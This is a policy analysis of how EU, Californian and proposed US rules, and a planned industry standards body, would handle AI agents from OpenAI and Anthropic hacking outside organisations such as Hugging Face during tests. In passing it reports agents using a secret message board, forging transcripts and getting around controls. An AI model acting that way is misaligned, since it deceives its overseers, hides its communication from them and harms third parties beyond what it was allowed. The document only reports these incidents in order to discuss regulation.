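The MONITOR Act would change release decisions most, because a company would need the regulator's agreement before launch, while under the other approaches the regulator has to find a reason to step in. If the evidence were unclear, the release would be delayed. The Columbia investigators similarly wanted NASA to require proof that a flight was safe, not proof that it was unsafe.

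The draft SAFE AI Act does more about the period before release. If evaluators had been inside OpenAI in June, they might have asked why agents were using a secret message board, though they would have needed access to the right logs and the confidence to interrupt a test. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have released about seven more flagship models by then.

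### Duties that reach inside the company

| Subject | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed to reduce risk | Published, with an explanation of any major change |
| Serious incidents | Report in 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
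| Internal deployment | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, subject to the AI Act's research exemption | The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The company sends the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Protection for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers |
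| Number of safety staff | "Appropriate" resources, with no figure | No rule |
| Independence of safety staff | The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products | No specific rule. The company describes its own internal governance |

Neither text sets a minimum number of safety staff, nor does the RAISE Act. The code requires a company's leaders to check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That list is sensible, given the Superalignment team's trouble getting computing power. But without an agreed benchmark, a regulator would struggle to prove that a safety team is too small. A fixed ratio would be easier to enforce, but a company could easily game it by moving its policy writers into the safety department.

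The code is more specific about independence, where it closely follows the three lines of defence. Heads of research or product are responsible for the risks their work creates, another executive monitors those risks, and an audit function checks both. A company that does all this, with a board committee overseeing it, is presumed to meet the code's rule on responsibilities, though companies can try to meet the rule in other ways.

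OpenAI made Mia Glaese responsible for both research and safety in July. This fits the code if Glaese owns the risks and someone else at executive level monitors them. If Glaese is also the monitor, OpenAI can't rely on the presumption. Making Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, the monitor wouldn't obviously solve the problem, because Jain reports to Glaese. A regulator could settle this by asking OpenAI who holds each role.

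The incident rules cover some accidents better than others. The code requires companies to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days. SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents forged transcripts during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether that provision applies.

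California's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to outside testers, so it may not have covered Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR. The law also doesn't clearly protect someone who thinks the company's rules are too weak, unless that person reasonably believes the company is creating a specific and substantial danger. New York's law has no whistleblower protection of its own.

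### The powers in use

In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched that month. This was the most forceful action against a release so far, and it was not taken under any of the laws in the table. A company's release decision is therefore not always final, even without a licensing law. But no federal statute sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, which makes such orders hard to predict. Developers don't know what standard to prepare for, and the public can't easily judge whether officials would treat a rival's model the same way.

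California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's own report gives the state useful evidence because it describes warning signs from late May and monitors that were not running. A lawsuit can also compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify, which SB 53 can't do by itself. For example, the best figure for OpenAI's safety staff came from testimony in another case.

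The drawback is that the next company to have an accident may publish less. The Commission has tried to reduce companies' fear of reporting incidents to it. Its template for serious incidents makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps with confidential reports to a regulator, but it doesn't stop an American prosecutor from quoting a company's blog.

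The Commission has moved more slowly. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents after their agents hacked outside organisations, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

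On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In the seven weeks since Virkkunen's speech, each company had released a new flagship model. The Commission's pace is not unreasonable for investigating a past failure, but it would be far too slow for deciding whether a new model should stay on sale.

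### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best legal defence is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The break-ins happened during tests. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts want to know whether the law needs updating to cover such cases.

The Commission could answer, among other things, that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions" and that the test involved Hugging Face's real servers. This argument has a weakness, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a test in a sandbox.

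A better argument relies on the duty in Article 55 to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the offence would be OpenAI's failure to foresee and prevent the break-in, so it would matter less where the agents were running. The companies can reply that a duty to assess the risks of development has little effect if the Act doesn't apply to development.

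The exemption is also weaker for a model that is already on sale. OpenAI was selling models from the GPT-5.6 Sol family when copies of Sol took part in the attack, so the test didn't come before that family's release. But nearly all the agents ran on the internal research model. The Commission's legal position is weakest for that model, which it can't recall because it was never on the market.

A company that builds a model into its own systems can sometimes avoid the EU AI Act if it uses them purely for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It is also hard to call it testing when engineers use a new model every day to write the company's code. A company would have a stronger case for exemption if it used the model only for scientific research, which the Act exempts separately.

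If the companies won the argument, they would have fewer legal duties during the tests in which they run their strongest models with the weakest safeguards. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring containment, monitoring and incident reports for tests in which a highly capable model can run code, without regulating the rest of the research.

### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The idea gained momentum from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

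*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. An earlier CNN report, cited by Rubio-Licht, described a body that would test models itself. Testing would be much more demanding, because the authority would need its own experts and computing power, as well as access to unreleased models. A working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive, but nobody has been named, and the reports don't explain who would choose the board or pay the staff.

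A shared body could require all three companies to finish the same tests before a launch, so that none would fall behind the other two by being careful. Common rules have this advantage in Gan's model. Shared definitions would also make incident reports comparable and give certified auditors a clearer idea of what to check. The companies know the technology and could change a standard within weeks when a test stopped working.

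But FINRA is a poor precedent for a body without government oversight. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine them or bar them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The planned authority has no published enforcement powers. A company that disliked a ruling might leave, and xAI or a Chinese developer might never join. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

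Critics also object to self-regulation in principle. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. The founding companies could write standards they already meet, which would make them look responsible without changing much. They might also cite the authority to argue against stricter laws. Boeing's experience shows that delegated oversight can fail even with a federal agency behind it, and this authority would not have one.

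The authority would be a much more credible check on its members if its board could delay a release, if the companies paid several years of funding in advance, and if it published every case in which a member ignored its advice. Without any of these features, it could still produce useful technical standards, much as METR did with its list of common elements, but each company would keep control of its release decisions.

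### The case against heavier rules

The strongest objection to giving officials a veto is probably their limited expertise. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, before the Commission's new powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, about a fifth of the number at OpenAI alone. Forty officials can check documents from several companies, but they can't repeat the tests for every model when flagship models arrive close together. A regulator that can't judge the evidence may approve whatever it gets or delay everything to protect itself. Outside experts can help, though many already work for the same few testing groups.

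Laws can also keep requiring tests that are no longer useful. Models soon become too capable for a benchmark to measure, as GPT-6 Astra did with ExploitBench, and the public would learn almost nothing if companies were still required to run it. The European code avoids this by calling for state-of-the-art methods, but a flexible standard is harder to enforce.

Legal reporting also takes safety researchers' time away from testing models. If ten of OpenAI's 200 safety staff worked full-time on legal reports, that would be 5%, a noticeable but tolerable loss. Different deadlines in Brussels, California and New York add work without adding much safety. But much of the required content overlaps. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the European code and SB 53, which suggests that one document can meet most of the requirements of both. Smaller firms would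 find the burden heavier, so California exempts them from most of the duties and the code simplifies some of its requirements for them.

Competition with China is a serious argument against long delays, because a slower American industry could leave the most capable models in the hands of developers with weaker safeguards. In hacking, UK AISI's tests suggest a lead of four to seven months over Chinese open-weight models. A four-week approval would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, while a six-month approval could use up most or all of it. The four-week loss wouldn't grow with each launch unless the approvals also slowed research, since every model would come out four weeks later than it otherwise would have.

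These objections apply mainly to rules that make a company wait for permission. A duty to report a cyberattack within five days doesn't delay a launch, and protecting whistleblowers places very little burden on a well-run company. Rules on securing model weights could even help the US keep its lead, because a thief who copies a model gets the results of the research without paying for it.
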